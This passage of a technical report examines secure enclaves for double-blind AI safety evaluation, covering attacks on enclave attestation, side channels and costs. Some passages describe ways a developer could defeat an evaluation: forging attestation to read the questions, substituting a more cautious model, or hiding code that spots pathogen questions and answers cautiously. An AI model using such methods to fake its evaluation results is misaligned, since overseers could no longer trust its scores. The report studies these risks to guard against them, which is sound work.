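It also supplies firmware that outsiders can't rebuild. Trask and colleagues note that every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator can't prepare a special version for one victim. But a flaw in it would affect everyone. NVIDIA's system is especially hard to inspect. Gu and colleagues had to work out parts of it by intercepting messages between components. They found that an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents identify different internal processors as responsible for attestation.

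An attestation service can approve a machine that should have failed. Evaluators can check signatures themselves, but they still depend on the manufacturer for the correct measurements of closed firmware. In the 2026 pilot, Google's own services signed and verified the report on the machine that ran Google's model. An independent service would be better, and InfoQ (2026) reports that the certificate company DigiCert now offers one for Google's cloud.

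Somebody also has to read the code, because a matching hash only confirms that an enclave runs the version a reviewer approved, and the reviewer may have overlooked a problem such as a login server. The company and the evaluator should each choose a reviewer, since a mistake that exposes the evaluator's questions may be harmless to the company's weights.

Finally, both sides have to trust whoever controls the building. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary attestation identifies the code but not the machine's location, so a genuine enclave could be running where an attacker has physical access to the hardware. The paper proposes adding evidence from a second security chip to tie the enclave to a known data centre.

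## How enclave protection fails and what can be done

An attacker who wants an enclave's secrets may control the building, the host machine's software, a neighbouring program, or some of the code inside the enclave. Chip makers try to defend against hostile host software, but not against someone who can open the machine.

### Physical attacks

In autumn 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker fits between a memory module and its slot, so data moving between the module and the processor passes through the board.

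The processor encrypts this data, but always in the same way. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to this weakness, deterministic encryption. The processor computes

C = E_K(a, P)

where P is the data, a is its address in memory, K is a secret key and C is the encrypted result. Since nothing else enters the calculation, the same data at the same address always looks the same. An attacker who cannot decrypt C can still recognise it when it comes back. If a memory location only ever holds "yes" or "no", the attacker sees two patterns, and learning what one of them means reveals every later answer.

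Intel's older enclaves for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, server chips dropped such protections so that they could encrypt up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack that uses an interposer board. KU Leuven puts the board's cost at under 50 euros. The board makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker reach protected data through an unprotected address. WireTap only observes memory traffic and builds a dictionary that matches encrypted values to the data they represent.

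TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, although earlier work had estimated that such equipment would cost about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Enclaves affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Intel SGX, AMD SEV |
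| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Listens | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Listens | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Discards writes | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 processors as platforms the work covers. The researchers broke AMD's Zen 5 generation even with ciphertext hiding enabled. This feature stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory but does not protect against a board on the memory bus.

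### How a stolen key defeats attestation

The most damaging result of TEE.fail was the theft of an attestation key, which Intel's chips use to prove that an enclave is genuine. When a processor signs something, it looks up entries in a small table, and the secret key determines which ones. The researchers recognised the encrypted entries and worked out the key from a single signature. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's service rated it as trusted.

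With that key they could sign a report about any software on any machine, even one without an enclave. They could also present an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. As a result, a web interface for a language model passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. Putting a hash of the GPU's report inside the processor's report would not prevent this, because whoever holds the stolen key can sign any hash.

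An attacker can use a key stolen from one machine to intercept data that an evaluator means to send to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on this kind of diversion led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The user verifies a genuine server but then encrypts the data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to the encrypted connection, and none stopped the diversion. Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp was among the affected systems. An evaluator therefore needs the report to include the connection key, and also needs to know which particular machine is answering.

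### Attacks that change memory

The DDRop attack, disclosed in September 2026, exploits a different omission in server enclaves, which encrypt memory but cannot check that it is current. The attack uses a board with $159 of parts that drops some writes to memory (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*). The processor then reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly, and keeps running.

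On Intel TDX they used this to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form and restore the original state. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. They also started a virtual machine of their own that contained a back door and overwrote its launch measurement, so that Intel's firmware signed a report describing trusted software. TDX's stronger memory-protection mode blocks the first attack but not the second.

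An attacker needs to visit the machine only once and can install the interposer board in minutes. After that, the attack runs entirely in software. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which an alert user might have noticed, but this one runs at full speed.

### Why the chip makers will not fix this

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix for TEE.fail, because SEV-SNP's threat model never included physical attacks. Intel takes the same position. Chuang and colleagues explain that the makers design server enclaves for data centres and leave physical security to the operator. They also report that Intel cannot change the encryption of existing chips with an update. *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

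The security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the exclusion of physical attacks. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he argues that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to cover, since their purpose is to separate whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it. He is right about what customers think they are buying, but the makers' written exclusions are the better guide for planning an evaluation. Research designs tend to make the same exclusions. For example, *PAL*M*, which proposes ways to attest facts about AI models, excludes interposers and swapped GPUs from its security claims.

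### When the operator is a party to the evaluation

These attacks suggest that a cloud operator with a skilled technician and a few hundred dollars of equipment could break an enclave alone. The usual claim is that the operator would have to collude with the chip maker.

That matters most when the operator also has a stake in the result. A company that tests its own model in its own data centre, as Google did in 2026, could gain from seeing the questions and from scoring well. By forging attestation, a dishonest company could read the questions and substitute a more cautious model to improve its score. The security news site The Hacker News quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying they could return incorrect output while the attestation still appeared to succeed.

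The same article says there is no evidence that anyone has used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. Using it would also be a considerable risk for a company, since staff would have to tamper with a machine and keep quiet about it. Reading prompts that arrive through an ordinary interface requires no tampering. An enclave in the company's own building therefore still gives an evaluator useful protection against curiosity, careless logging and a single dishonest administrator who has no access to the hardware, but much less against a decision by the company itself to break in.

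Moving the machine to the evaluator's office reverses the problem, because the evaluator or a burglar could then open it and try to extract the weights. A model owner therefore has good reason to refuse.

### Attacks through the host's software

Some attacks use only software, so the attacker needs no physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes one against AMD SEV-SNP. When the machine starts, a security processor fills in a table recording who owns each part of memory. The researchers redirected this work to a device they controlled, so start-up finished normally but left important protections unset. They could then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, or make a malicious machine present a harmless machine's measurement.

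The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on one Zen 5 processor. The attacker must control both the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) and the firmware that starts the server, as a cloud operator normally does.

The second attack in that article, Skyfall, requires only control of the hypervisor. *SKYFALL* explains that an AMD processor can leave traces of protected data in its cache (a small, fast memory), where the host's software can sample them. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, but they had modified the machine to pause at a convenient moment.

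AMD does promise protection against a hostile host, so it issued fixes for both attacks, dated 12 August 2026. Customers must get them through their server makers. AMD planned to deliver the firmware packages for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. An evaluator starting work in December should ask for proof that the machine has both fixes.

Requiring recent firmware normally keeps unpatched machines out. But an attacker who has the secret from which a chip derives its signing keys can calculate the key for a newer firmware version and make an outdated machine pass as an updated one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting that secret from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors with software alone. The sensible response is to stop accepting Milan processors for this work.

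### What timing and traffic reveal about a language model

Even an enclave that keeps its memory secret leaves visible traces of what it does. Before a language model reads a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table. The host may be able to observe which parts of memory the tokenizer uses, which depend on the words in the prompt. *OTRO* (2026) cites TDXRay, an attack on Intel TDX that rebuilt users' prompts with over 90% similarity to the originals, across several families of models. A company could spoil a secret test by training on questions recovered this accurately. *OTRO* proposes rearranging the tokenizer's memory accesses so that their pattern no longer depends on the text.

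Another customer on the same server may also learn something about a model's answers, without special privileges. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, ran a program on one GPU while a language model ran on another. Both GPUs used the same main memory, so the program's reads slowed down when the model was writing a lot. The researchers used the length of these slow periods to rank the model's answers by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). When a model's refusals were shorter than its other answers, they could also detect refusals with up to 95.5% accuracy, averaged over refusals and answers.

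In a safety test, the share of dangerous questions that the model refuses may be the result that the parties want to keep confidential. But the attack failed on about a third of newly started models, and it did not work on a production system that moved data in short bursts. The researchers tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, using workstation and server cards rather than the H100 or B200 GPUs that usually run the largest models. Putting the two customers on separate memory controllers left the attacker able only to guess.

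Network traffic can leak similar facts. Encryption hides the words of an answer but not how many packets carry it, how large they are or when they leave. In an evaluation, unlike a chat service, nobody needs to read the answers as they appear, so the enclave can hold them all until the end and send one message of fixed size. Hiding the running time takes more computation. If answers average 300 tokens and the longest has 2,000, making every answer equally long means generating almost seven times as many tokens.

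Little is known about how much a large model leaks when it runs inside a GPU enclave. Forough and colleagues list leakage during text generation as an open problem. Researchers have not systematically studied leakage inside enclaves from the model's attention calculations, its cache of earlier results, or speculative decoding, a shortcut in which a small model guesses the next words and the large one checks them. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that recovered a secret word from 88.7% of prompts by measuring electromagnetic signals, but on small devices and with prompts that all followed one simple pattern. The result doesn't establish how much, if anything, an attacker could learn this way from a rack of servers.

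### When the code inside is the problem

An enclave gives its own software access to the secrets, so a bug in that software can expose them despite the hardware protection. A badly written file reader could let a specially made weights file take over the program that handles the evaluator's questions. An evaluator's test code could exploit a bug to copy weights into its results. Each side's material should therefore run in its own restricted process, with a small, reviewed program passing data between them.

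Deliberate leaks are harder to rule out. Song and colleagues also tested a sender that cooperated with the spying program by alternating between heavy memory use and idling. It transmitted 20 bits per second with almost no errors. At that rate, sending 3,000 questions of 200 characters each would take nearly three days without compression, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take 13 seconds. If that key protected the questions, anyone who had recorded them in encrypted form could then read them all. Cutting off the network would not stop this kind of leak, so the owner's inference code needs an outside review and no other customers should share the machine.

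### Choosing and inspecting the site

A neutral data centre removes the most obvious motive for a physical attack. Its staff could still take a bribe, and a government could order them to open a machine. The owner would also have to send valuable weights to a place it doesn't control, and a small nonprofit probably could not guard them well enough. A locked rack in a commercial data centre, with one key for each side, may be a workable compromise.

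Inspectors can examine the machine before the test, seal it and keep a camera on it, but they may still miss an interposer. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone could swap in modified memory modules during delivery, and KU Leuven says that an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. A better precaution is to buy the memory independently and install it while both sides watch.

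The inspectors should also record the identity of each processor, because otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether the inspected machine is the one responding. Chuang and colleagues suggest such a list of approved processors. The list works only if nobody has already stolen a listed processor's key, so new processors with a documented history are safer than ones that have been in a cloud for two years.

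Rezabek and colleagues propose a proof of location, and *TEE Anchor* describes a method in which an organisation endorses its own machines. Both are easier to apply on a large scale. They help against an unknown person running a server at home, but proof that a machine is in a data centre gives little assurance if the suspected attacker owns that data centre.

### Several vendors, and revoking keys

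The parties could run the same test on Intel and AMD machines and compare the scores, so an attacker would have to fake both to avoid detection. If an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each machine, independently, the chance of faking both scores is 0.05², or 0.25%. But each machine needs a complete copy of the questions and weights, so adding the second machine raises the chance of a leak from 5% to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

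The calculation also makes using two vendors look safer than it is, because the same interposer can work against both makers' chips and one operator may run both machines. Using two vendors makes the most sense when the questions are not very sensitive but the public needs to trust the score.

If someone discovers that an attestation key has leaked, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate, and evaluators who check for revocation will reject the machine. Revocation doesn't help when nobody has noticed the theft, and the key stolen in TEE.fail came from a machine in good standing. Revocation also can't recover questions or weights that have already leaked, so evaluators should plan to replace their questions whenever they seriously suspect a leak.

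### Purpose-built facilities

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers designed from the start to protect trained models against the most capable governments. The design aims for Security Level 5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. RAND would divide the system into strictly separated parts and connect them with data diodes, which physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most important components behave as specified.

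For an evaluation, questions could enter through one diode and a score could leave through another. This would address many of the weaknesses above, because outsiders would have no physical access and could not spy from a neighbouring program. RAND says existing technology is sufficient, but it is still recommending detailed designs and prototypes.

The facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilots, not for general use. They would suit a fixed set of questions about weapons much better than research that often requires new tools. RAND's main concern is the theft of models, so a facility that belongs to the model owner could keep foreign spies away from the weights and still leave the evaluator's questions exposed to the owner's staff. An evaluator would therefore need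 a say in who runs the facility.

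## What confidential computing costs in speed and money

A language model runs more slowly in a secure enclave than on an ordinary machine. Published reductions in speed range from under 1% to more than 50%, and much of that variation comes from the software that sends work to the GPU.

### Where the time goes

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. The extra time goes into transferring data between the main processor and the GPU, sending the GPU commands, and passing intermediate results between GPUs.

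Commands are often the largest cost. The main processor normally sends them one at a time, and a single step of text generation can take hundreds. Asad and Grunseid, of the enclave company Confidential.ai, measured 3.45 microseconds per command on an ordinary B200 and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, where commands travel over an encrypted channel. The extra time per step is therefore roughly

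extra time = number of commands × 12 microseconds

Protection adds a delay of 12 microseconds to each command sent to the GPU. When software sends the commands individually, the delays in a step with 181 commands add up to about 2.2 milliseconds, nearly as long as the whole step takes without protection. Software can also record the commands once and then replay the whole sequence with a single command, so the delay occurs only once per step. Asad and Grunseid tested both methods with a small program that imitates a language model.

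| How the program sends commands | Ordinary mode, per step | Confidential mode, per step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 140% |
| As one recording | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 4% |

The formula accounts for only about 60% of the increase in the first row, so something else must also slow down commands sent one by one. Recording removes nearly all of it.

Real software gains less from recording because it rarely records a whole step. vLLM, a popular free program for running language models, splits its recording at every attention layer and still sends about 185 commands per step. With eight requests at once, the speed of a 9-billion-parameter model fell 33%, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

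Copying each new token from the GPU to the main processor can also cause a delay. Normally this happens in the background, but in confidential mode the program scheduling the work may have to stop and wait for the copy, which leaves the GPU idle (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*). Newer software gives the copying to a separate worker. When Asad and Grunseid made this change on one GPU, the time per token fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode.

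Bulk transfers slow down even more. Verma and Drean found that transfer speed on the usual fast route from the processor to a B300 GPU dropped from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11. At those speeds, loading 60 gigabytes of weights takes 5 to 15 seconds instead of one. The slowdown hardly matters once the model is running, since only a few kilobytes move per token.

Traffic between GPUs slows down too. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that encrypted links lost 10–18% of their capacity and that a small message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. They attribute this slowdown to encryption. Verma and Drean doubt that encryption explains the delay, because they measured almost the same delay on H200s, which don't encrypt these links. They suspect the cause is fixed set-up work in NVIDIA's closed firmware. Whatever the cause, using fewer GPUs helps. One 229-billion-parameter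 model lost about 3% of its speed on eight GPUs but 1.5% on four, and four GPUs delivered 94% of the output of eight.

### Why the measurements disagree

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, part of Mozilla, tested a rented Google machine with one H100. Running the small model Mistral-7B, the machine produced 1,458.65 tokens per second in ordinary mode and 1,239.26 in confidential mode.

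The paper calls this a drop of 17.7%, but it divides the difference by the slower speed. Measured from normal speed, the drop is 15%. The 17.7% figure is how much more machine time a customer needs to do the same work.

| | Wang and colleagues | Asad and Grunseid |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One H100 with Intel TDX | One to eight B200s with Intel TDX |
| Software running the model | Not named | vLLM and SGLang, with and without changes for confidential mode |
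| Loss when generating text | 15% for a 7-billion-parameter model, 17% for a 30-billion-parameter model | 1–3% if well configured, 30–40% if not |
| Slowdown in training | Not tested | 10–13% on eight GPUs |

These results are compatible. Verma and Drean suggest planning for a loss of about 14% on a fully loaded Hopper machine and 25–30% on a Blackwell machine if the software hasn't been adapted to confidential mode. Wang and colleagues' machine was fully loaded. Their timings imply answers of about 1,000 tokens, so it was finishing about 1.5 requests per second while 10 per second arrived. Unadapted software would explain a 15% loss and is probably the reason for it, but they didn't trace the cause of the slowdown.

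The 1–3% figure also depends on the length of the answers. On eight GPUs, with prompts of 1,024 tokens, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. The GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while reading the prompt, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens. A safety test with long prompts and one-word answers could therefore lose much more than 3%, even with good software.

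The slowdown also depends on the number of simultaneous requests. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 with unadapted vLLM on eight B300s. Confidential computing increased the time between tokens by 118% for a single short request, but by 49% for 32 simultaneous long ones. An evaluator with thousands of prepared questions can avoid the worst of the slowdown by sending them in large batches, but a person trying to trick the model in conversation can't.

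*Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), a study from the enclave company Phala, reports a speed loss of "under 5%" for typical queries. Many people quote this figure but credit it to NVIDIA in 2023. Phala's summary of the same study, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), gives under 7%.

In other tests, the slowdown varied widely with the conditions. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports performance losses of 4–8% on H100 GPUs. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports less than 1% added delay for a model with 32 billion parameters and prompts of about 8,000 tokens. But when Schambach and colleagues gave an H200 short prompts and asked for short answers, the time between tokens rose by 35–74%.

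NVIDIA has since published its own measurements in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, with a headline figure of 98% of normal performance. In its table, throughput on B300s running software adapted to confidential mode fell by 1.0–7.5% across 14 settings, averaging 3.9%. A loss below 5% is therefore realistic for a well-prepared system but a poor assumption for a first attempt. Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15–25% extra capacity on a single H100 and then testing the actual workload.

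### What researchers lose besides speed

Besides turning off the GPU's performance counters, NVIDIA deliberately restricts fine timing and the tracing of individual operations in confidential mode, because both could leak secrets. Asad and Grunseid warn that a standard GPU timer can return negative numbers. Some programs time several ways of doing a calculation and keep the fastest, so a bad timer can make them choose a slow one. Anthropic and Pattern Labs write in their joint paper that enclaves also disable breakpoints, which programmers use to pause a program and inspect it.

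Researchers can still time a whole job with an ordinary clock. The practical approach is to find and fix slow code on an unprotected machine with an open model, then move the code into the enclave.

Confidential computing slows research on a model's internals even more. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. The think tank ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs and copied out its activations with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. Confidential mode added 33–38% to the running time.

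The tool is slow because it can't copy activations while the GPU replays recorded commands. It has to turn recording off, so the CPU sends each command separately. The times below show how much each cause adds to the slowdown.

| How the model ran | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded commands | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Commands sent one by one | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
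| One by one, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

Turning recording off made the model more than three times slower even without protection, a much bigger slowdown than confidential mode caused. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning recording off only for the layers a researcher wants to read. Nobody has built this into the tool yet, but it would help most people who study a few layers at a time.

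Fine-tuning has a similar problem. Verma and Drean found that confidential computing reduced the speed of ordinary fine-tuning by 18–21%, and that of LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, by 30–32%. LoRA does less arithmetic per step but needs much of the same coordination. LoRA may still cost less overall, though by a smaller margin than usual.

### A budget for 10 million tokens

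The table assumes an evaluation of 10,000 questions, with replies averaging 1,000 tokens. It uses Wang and colleagues' speeds for Mistral-7B. For comparison, it includes a prototype for double-blind evaluation that ran its model on CPUs alone, at 1.84 tokens per second.

| Machine | Tokens per second | Time for 10 million tokens | Machine cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, unprotected | 1,458.65 | 1.9 hours | $21 |
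| One H100, confidential | 1,239.26 | 2.2 hours | $25 |
| Processor-only prototype | 1.84 | 63 days | $1,500, assuming $1 an hour |

The H100 costs are based on the on-demand price of $10.92 an hour that Holori's *GCP a3-highgpu-1g Price* listed in April 2026 for the type of machine Wang and colleagues rented. Google also charges for TDX, which would add about 20 cents an hour for this machine at the rates in a January 2025 copy of Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing*. The protection therefore adds about $4 to the cost of the whole job, nearly all of it for the extra 20 minutes of machine time.

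Availability may be a bigger problem than price. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, customers can get confidential H100s only as "spot" machines, which Google can take back at short notice, or through "flex-start", which may mean waiting for a free machine. If Google takes back a machine during a test, the enclave's memory is lost, and both sides have to check a new enclave before continuing.

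Other providers charge less for H100s. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prices from $1.49 to $6.98 per GPU-hour. But a cheap GPU is useful for this work only if the provider lets customers turn on confidential mode and obtain attestation for both processors.

Processor enclaves aren't always slow, even if one processor-only prototype was. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters on Intel server processors. Using an enclave reduced throughput by less than 10% when the model fitted on one processor. For a 7-billion-parameter model handling a few short requests, a confidential H100 GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a processor enclave. The GPU no longer cost more when it handled many requests or long prompts, as it would in a large evaluation.

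The largest models need more GPUs but also produce tokens quickly. In one set of runs, Asad and Grunseid's 229-billion-parameter model produced 2,582 tokens per second on eight B200s in ordinary mode and 2,510 in confidential mode. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a November 2026 median of $5.45 per GPU-hour for the newest group of GPUs. At that price, 10 million tokens would cost about $47 in ordinary mode and $48 in confidential mode. If unadapted software reduced throughput by 30%, they would cost $67. A B200 probably rents for more than the median, since the group also includes a much cheaper gaming card.

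Making every answer the same length hides the lengths from someone watching the machine, but it can add far more time and money than encryption does. If it multiplied the number of tokens by almost seven, the 10-million-token job would take 15 hours on the confidential H100 and cost about $166.

Staff time costs more than any of these machines. If one engineer on each side spends a week reviewing code, testing the system and agreeing on the outputs, their 80 hours of work would cost $8,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, or about 320 times the cost of the confidential H100. Leaving the machine on for the 40 working hours of that week would add $445. Waiting for approval can also take longer than the encryption. In one double-blind test, an approval took 28 minutes.

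Reusing a reviewed system would therefore save much more money than making the encryption faster. The second evaluation could take only a few hours of staff time if the two sides kept the same software and changed only the questions. New software would require another review, and so would an update meant to make confidential mode faster.

### Models spread over many machines

None of these benchmarks ran one model across several machines, which the largest models may need. Asad and Grunseid explain that the loss could be much greater there because confidential mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, as they normally can, so data has to pass through the main processor on each machine. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 without protection. How much this slows a model depends on how often its parts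 exchange data, so the slowdown can't be estimated by multiplying the single-machine figures.

Asad and Grunseid didn't measure start-up time either. Schambach and colleagues found that attesting a processor and its GPU took about 1.2 seconds, but they ran every service on the same machine and skipped some checks that their pre-production hardware couldn't pass. Fetching and decrypting a large model's weights would probably take much longer.

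New hardware may reduce both problems. Asad and Grunseid expect that network cards could read GPU memory again if both devices supported encrypting links directly, without the shared buffer. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 GPUs in one rack and encrypts all the links between them, but the article doesn't include a measured loss of speed. An evaluator planning to use such a rack should run a few hundred questions on it with confidential computing on and off before setting a budget.

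## Evaluating a secret model with secret test questions

In a double-blind evaluation, the model owner never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the weights. Both sides load their material into a secure enclave, which runs the test and releases only what they agreed to. OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the British government in 2024, a team at Cambridge University built its own version in 2025, and Google ran one on a Gemini model in 2026. Only Google's trial used a model and questions that their owners wanted to keep secret.

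### What secret questions protect against

Evaluators mainly fear contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data. If a model gives dangerous answers to 10% of new questions but has learned in training to refuse half of the test questions, the measured rate will be 5%. In general, the measured rate is u(1 − c), where u is the true rate and c is the share of test questions the model has learned to refuse.

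Trask and colleagues' paper on Google's pilot cites a 2026 study by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that contamination inflates scores more when more of the test has leaked and when the model is larger.

Contamination can be accidental. A company might store an evaluator's prompts with its other traffic, and an engineer who has never heard of the evaluator might later train a model on that traffic.

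Secret questions don't stop a company from picking its best result. Trask and colleagues cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The study found that one company had tested 27 private versions of a model and published the top score. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. On a test of 1,000 questions with a true score of 90%, that is almost two percentage points. A company could do the same with 27 double-blind tests, so the evaluator should limit the number of versions or publish every result.

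### From agreement to shutdown

Trask and colleagues describe a procedure built on PySyft, the software that also handles remote execution.

1. The owner prepares the weights and inference code, and the evaluator prepares the questions and the code that will run the test. They agree to work together.
2. One of them rents an enclave and pays for it. It starts with PySyft and an operating system that has remote login, keyboard and screen turned off.
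3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation report and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side loads a mock version of its model or questions for the other to test against. They can skip this if the model uses a standard interface.
5. Each side uploads its real material and its code over an encrypted connection. It may black out parts of the code. They also settle who will receive the result.
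6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to the agreed recipients.
8. The enclave shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

The real questions and weights enter the enclave in step 5, before anyone has approved the code that will use them. Until that approval, only PySyft stops one side from running code the other hasn't seen. The check in step 3 therefore has to cover PySyft, and someone must have reviewed its source code.

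### Approving code one may not read

Step 6 is the hardest. Neither side wants to show all of its code, but each has to be sure that the other's code won't send its secrets out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues start from the fact that every program consists of smaller functions, and those of smaller ones still. At the bottom are operations such as adding two arrays of numbers, which are public knowledge and contain no trade secrets. The owner can therefore black out the sensitive lines, provided that those lines call only functions on an agreed list, called an allow-list. A tool named syft-restrict checks this inside the enclave. In an invented example, the evaluator might see:

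```
def layer(x, weights):
    x = normalise(x)
    [14 lines redacted; they call only matmul, add, softmax, reshape]
    return x
```

If no function on the list can open a network connection or write a file, the hidden lines can't send the questions anywhere, whatever they calculate. This approach suits models written in PyTorch or JAX, a similar library from Google, because the functions in those libraries are public and most of them only do arithmetic.

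The checker has to be strict because Python offers many ways to call a function without writing out its name, such as assembling the name from fragments while the program runs. Some functions are also riskier than they look. For example, PyTorch's command for loading a saved model can run code hidden in the file if the programmer turns off its default restriction.

An allow-list also doesn't stop a programmer from rigging the hidden code. Using only multiplication and comparison, a programmer can build a filter that recognises questions about pathogens and switches to cautious answers. The evaluator's questions would stay secret, but the score would be false. An automatic check of function names can't catch this, though a neutral reviewer who reads the whole program could.

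The evaluator's hidden code is harder to restrict. Trask and colleagues want it to call only functions that neither use the network nor leak the owner's intellectual property, but it isn't clear which functions qualify. Code that can read the weights can use plain arithmetic to encode some of them in the digits of a score. It would be safer to run the evaluator's code as a separate program that can send text to the model and read its replies but can't access the weights.

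Finally, the method assumes that a model's code breaks down into public parts. Big companies often write their own fast versions of standard calculations and keep those secret too. This was the main obstacle in Google's pilot.

### OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute, 2024

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial run that used a public model and public data in place of secret ones. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, instead of one of its own. The UK AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset.

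Each organisation ran a PySyft server on its own machines. A third copy of PySyft ran in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services checked the attestation. The organisations had to change their firewall rules to let the servers talk to each other, which security departments are reluctant to do. OpenMined has since listed avoiding new holes in firewalls among the practical problems that academic work on privacy technology mostly overlooks.

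A researcher wrote the test against mock assets and submitted it. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code, and a shared log recorded every action. The servers then sent the model and the five rows to the enclave, the researcher received the results, and the enclave shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The team considers this its main finding and wants future research to look for ways to avoid the long approvals.

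Half an hour is probably a low estimate for a real evaluation. It leaves out installing the servers and the time each organisation needed to get permission to take part. The team had planned to assess the burden of getting permission but gives no figure for it. Because the model and data were public, there was also little reason to read the code suspiciously. However, approval time depends on the code, not the number of questions, so a test with 12,000 questions might take no longer to approve than a test with five.

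The trial provided little evidence about secrecy because the researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which the team could not yet hide. Participants also found the technical detail overwhelming and asked for something like the padlock that a web browser shows for an encrypted connection. Such a symbol would help people who only want to read a published score, but an evaluator with secret questions would still have to know what it stands for or pay someone who does.

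### The Cambridge prototype, 2025

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses how a customer can know that the model they are using is the one that passed the test, a question the other two trials left open.

In this design, an auditor first agrees the questions and audit code with a regulator. The company never sees them, but the regulator does, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can criticise a secret test. The auditor and the company then load their encrypted material into an enclave. The enclave runs the audit code in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can tamper with the rest of the system, and produces a single result, R. It then signs a statement that ties R to the hashes of the model, the audit code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.

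Customers then use the model through another enclave, which fetches the statement from the log. When the company loads its model, the enclave calculates the hash and stops if it differs from the audited one. With each answer the customer gets a signed record covering

H(model) ‖ prompt ‖ answer ‖ R

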